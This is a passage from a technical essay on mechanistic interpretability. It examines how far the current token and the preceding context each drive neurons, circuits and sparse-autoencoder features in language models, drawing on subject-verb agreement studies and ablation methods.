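Normally $G$ averaged 3.48. Replacing the group's activations with their averages lowered it to 0.76, a drop of 78%. Replacing them with the values from the paired phrase, in which only the subject's number differed, lowered it to −2.29, so the model now preferred the wrong verb. Changing the subject itself would have given −3.48. The swap therefore had

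$$\frac{3.48 - (-2.29)}{3.48 - (-3.48)} \approx 83\%$$

of the effect of changing the subject. The first result shows that the model relies on information in these components. The second shows that they carry enough information about the subject to reverse the choice of verb.

A swap can also test the effect of the current token if the replacement value comes from a run with the same prefix but a different last token. Doing both kinds of swap would extend the crossed design from activations to the model's output.

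For neurons that are usually active, setting the activation to zero can give very different results from setting it to the average. One of the seven GPT-2 neurons has an average activation of 0.79. At a token where its activation is also 0.79, setting it to zero removes all of its output, while setting it to the average changes nothing. A large effect from zeroing such a neuron could therefore come from removing output that the neuron produces regardless of the current text.

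Averaging over many tokens can also hide an effect. In the same layer, *Darkness Visible* set a different group of five neurons to zero and found that perplexity rose by only 0.2% overall. But it rose by 2.4% at tokens where few of the seven usually active neurons were active, and fell by 0.4% where most of them were.

### Circuits of active neurons

A circuit is a subset of a model's components that accounts for a particular behaviour. Researchers often look for one by scoring the components on a set of inputs and keeping the highest-scoring ones. As with pruning based on the prompt, a circuit found this way applies to new texts only if the same neurons matter there.

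Arora and colleagues looked for circuits for subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, which has about 459,000 feed-forward neurons. They used four sentence templates, such as "The parents" and "The secretaries near the cars". For each template, they scored the neurons on 300 pairs of sentences, kept the highest-scoring ones and set the rest to their average activations. On 40 new pairs, about 100 neurons were enough to control the choice of verb. About 200 neurons reproduced the model's behaviour almost perfectly, and removing them eliminated almost all of it.

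Researchers had generally believed they needed learned features to find circuits this small. Arora and colleagues attribute the difference to two choices. They measured activations inside the feed-forward layer, before it combines them into its output, which made circuits about 100 times smaller. They also used a better method of scoring neurons.

The 100 neurons are the ones that must vary for the model to distinguish singular from plural in sentences built from one template. The 40 test pairs used the same template as the 300 training pairs, so they didn't test other kinds of sentences. Neurons outside the circuit kept their average activations. A neuron that is equally active for every sentence in the template could therefore be essential for predicting any verb at all and still not be needed in the circuit, because replacing its activation with the average would do no harm. Arora and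 colleagues also count the same neuron at two positions as two, so there may be fewer than 100 distinct neurons.

Scoring neurons by activation times gradient, as Song and colleagues did, can also miss neurons whose silence matters. A neuron at exactly zero scores zero, however much the output would change if it became active. If a researcher traced a circuit using only singular subjects, the layer 14 neuron that responds to plural subjects would score close to zero. Using the difference in activation between paired singular and plural inputs avoids this, because the neuron's activation differs by 2.94 between them.

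Yao and colleagues tested how well a circuit carries over to new contexts. They used phrases like "The guard near the doctors" to find the circuit, which consists of 18 neurons and one attention head, then swapped its activations in other kinds of sentences. The percentages are the effect of the swap relative to the effect of changing the subject's grammatical number.

| Kind of text | Example | Effect of the swap |
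|---|---|---|
| Original template | The guard near the doctors | 83% |
| Opening phrase added | At the office, the guard near the doctors | 85% |
| Relative clause | The guard that liked the doctor | 89% |
| Relative clause ending in a verb | The guard that the doctor liked | 80% |
| Wikipedia | The songs on the album | 82% |
| Adverb added | The guard near the doctors often | 42% |

Only the adverb made much difference among the changes to the context. Even the added opening, which moved every later word to a new position, had little effect. With the adverb, the model still chose the correct verb, and its preference was slightly stronger than in the original template, so other components must have carried much of the information.

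Yao and colleagues suggest that the circuit's last neurons may work only when the prediction comes straight after a noun phrase. That suggestion doesn't fit the phrases ending in "liked", where the swap had 80% of the full effect. Adding "often" changes both the current token and the context, so the result can't show which change made the circuit less effective. Putting different adverbs and verbs after the same prefixes would help to separate the effects of token and context.

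Another study gives more reason for pessimism. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) found a separate circuit, defined as a set of connections between components, for each of 1,000 agreement sentences in GPT-2 Small. The sentence templates fell into two groups, and circuits from different groups shared almost no connections. In one case, a circuit that encouraged plural verbs in one sentence encouraged singular verbs when applied to another.

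The studies used different models and mostly measured different things. Wu and colleagues compared which connections the circuits contained, while Yao and colleagues tested what one circuit did in new sentences. Circuits with different connections could still do the same job. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) notes that earlier work on the stability of circuits across inputs had not tested whether structural differences led to functional ones. It also cites a study of Gemma 2B that found agreement circuits were consistent across English and Spanish. The reversed effect in Wu and colleagues' example is a reason for caution, but it is only one example. A circuit found with one template should be treated as a circuit for that template until someone tests it on others.

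### Token and context in learned features

Many researchers study learned features instead of neurons. They train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that approximates each activation vector as a combination of a few directions from a large set. Each direction is a feature, and most features are silent at any given token. Several studies have measured how much these features depend on the current token, but none has used a full crossed design.

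In *Tokenized SAEs*, Dooms and Wilhelm (2025) estimated that 35–45% of the features in a widely used set of sparse autoencoders for GPT-2 Small mainly represent common single tokens. To find out which tokens activate a feature, they gave the model each token in its vocabulary, preceded only by a beginning-of-sequence marker to avoid the unusual activations at the first position. In layer 8, single tokens activated 76% of the features. Context may still affect those features, since one that responds to "bank" alone might be silent at "bank" in some texts.

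Dooms and Wilhelm think that this happens because short sequences of common words dominate the training data. Their solution is to give the autoencoder a fixed vector for each token:

$$\hat a = W f + b + L(t)$$

Here $\hat a$ is the reconstructed activation vector, $f$ contains the feature activations, $W$ and $b$ are learned weights and biases, and $L(t)$ is the vector for the current token $t$. The features no longer have to represent what $L(t)$ already supplies. In the new autoencoders, fewer than 5% of features responded to single tokens. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) likewise argues that training on individual token positions favours surface-level features.

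The distinction between the current token and the preceding context matters for claims about abstract features. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) selected features that were much more active on step-by-step reasoning than on ordinary text. They then inserted a few of the words that most activated each feature into ordinary text. This raised the activation of 45–90% of the features, depending on the model, layer and dataset.

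That range includes effects as small as 0.2 standard deviations. In the main results, 23–66% of features showed a large effect, of at least 0.8. Ma and colleagues also inserted words in several ways and used the strongest result. One way added the words that usually come before the token. The percentages therefore measure how often a short phrase is enough to produce an effect, and probably overstate the effect of the current token alone.

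Features that didn't respond to inserted words weren't necessarily reasoning features. For 248 of them, an AI model wrote ordinary text meant to activate the feature and reworded reasoning text to try to silence it. None of the 248 met the researchers' standard for a genuine reasoning feature. Dependence on context therefore isn't enough to show that an abstract label such as "reasoning" is right.

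Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), a September note with preliminary results, provides the clearest evidence that context shapes learned features. Adam Jermyn and Wes Gurnee used Jaccard similarity to compare the features active in English texts and their French translations. The overlap rose with the length of the text. This could have been an artefact of longer samples, so they compared only the first and last sentences of each paragraph, which are about equally long on average. The last sentences usually had more features in common across the two languages.

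As a baseline, Jermyn and Gurnee also compared unrelated English and French sentences. The result was reversed for these, with less overlap between the last sentences than between the first. If more features were generally active later in a text, the overlap would have risen for unrelated sentences too. They conclude that the model builds a richer understanding as it reads.

The unusual state of the first token might explain part of the baseline result. If the calculation included that position, unrelated first sentences would share its features regardless of topic. But the same effect would raise the overlap between translated first sentences, so it can't explain why translated last sentences overlap more. First and last sentences may also differ in content, so a stronger test would put the same sentence at the beginning and end of different paragraphs.

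### Whether neurons are the right unit

One objection is that a neuron may not correspond to a single concept, in which case there may be no single answer to whether the token or the context controls it. For example, if a neuron responds both to the word "bank" in any text and to any word in a passage about rivers, its average token and context effects would describe neither response well.

Avrahamy and colleagues provide some evidence for this. They looked for directions, which they call channels, that are close to a neuron's input weights and match a small group of vocabulary items strongly and most others weakly. When they removed a channel from the weights, the neuron's activation fell close to zero on texts they had matched to that channel and hardly changed on texts matched to other channels.

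The test itself produces part of this contrast. It pairs each text with the channel that has the largest dot product $v \cdot x$, where $x$ is the neuron's input. Removing the channel subtracts $(w \cdot v)(v \cdot x)$ from the neuron's response to $x$, so the removal should have its largest effect on those texts. The method also searches for directions that match vocabulary items, so it may be better at finding responses to particular words than responses to a broader context. Still, the size of the contrast suggests that many neurons have several responses that researchers can study separately.

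The best unit of analysis may also be a direction that involves many neurons. In Pythia-1B, Yao and colleagues found that a single direction in an attention head's 256-dimensional output carried almost all of the output's information about whether the subject was singular or plural. Subject-verb agreement weakened by 71% when they replaced the head's activity along that direction with its average, and by 67% when they replaced the whole output.

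Arora and colleagues give practical reasons for studying neurons. A sparse autoencoder only approximates the model's activations, so some of the computation is left in an error term that researchers can't interpret. Neurons are part of the model itself, and with the right scoring method, circuits for subject-verb agreement built from neurons were about as small as those built from learned features.

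The neuron is a natural unit to study when the goal is to save computation, but a channel or a learned feature may be better for finding out what the model represents. With any of these units, researchers still need to separate the effect of the current token from that of the preceding context.
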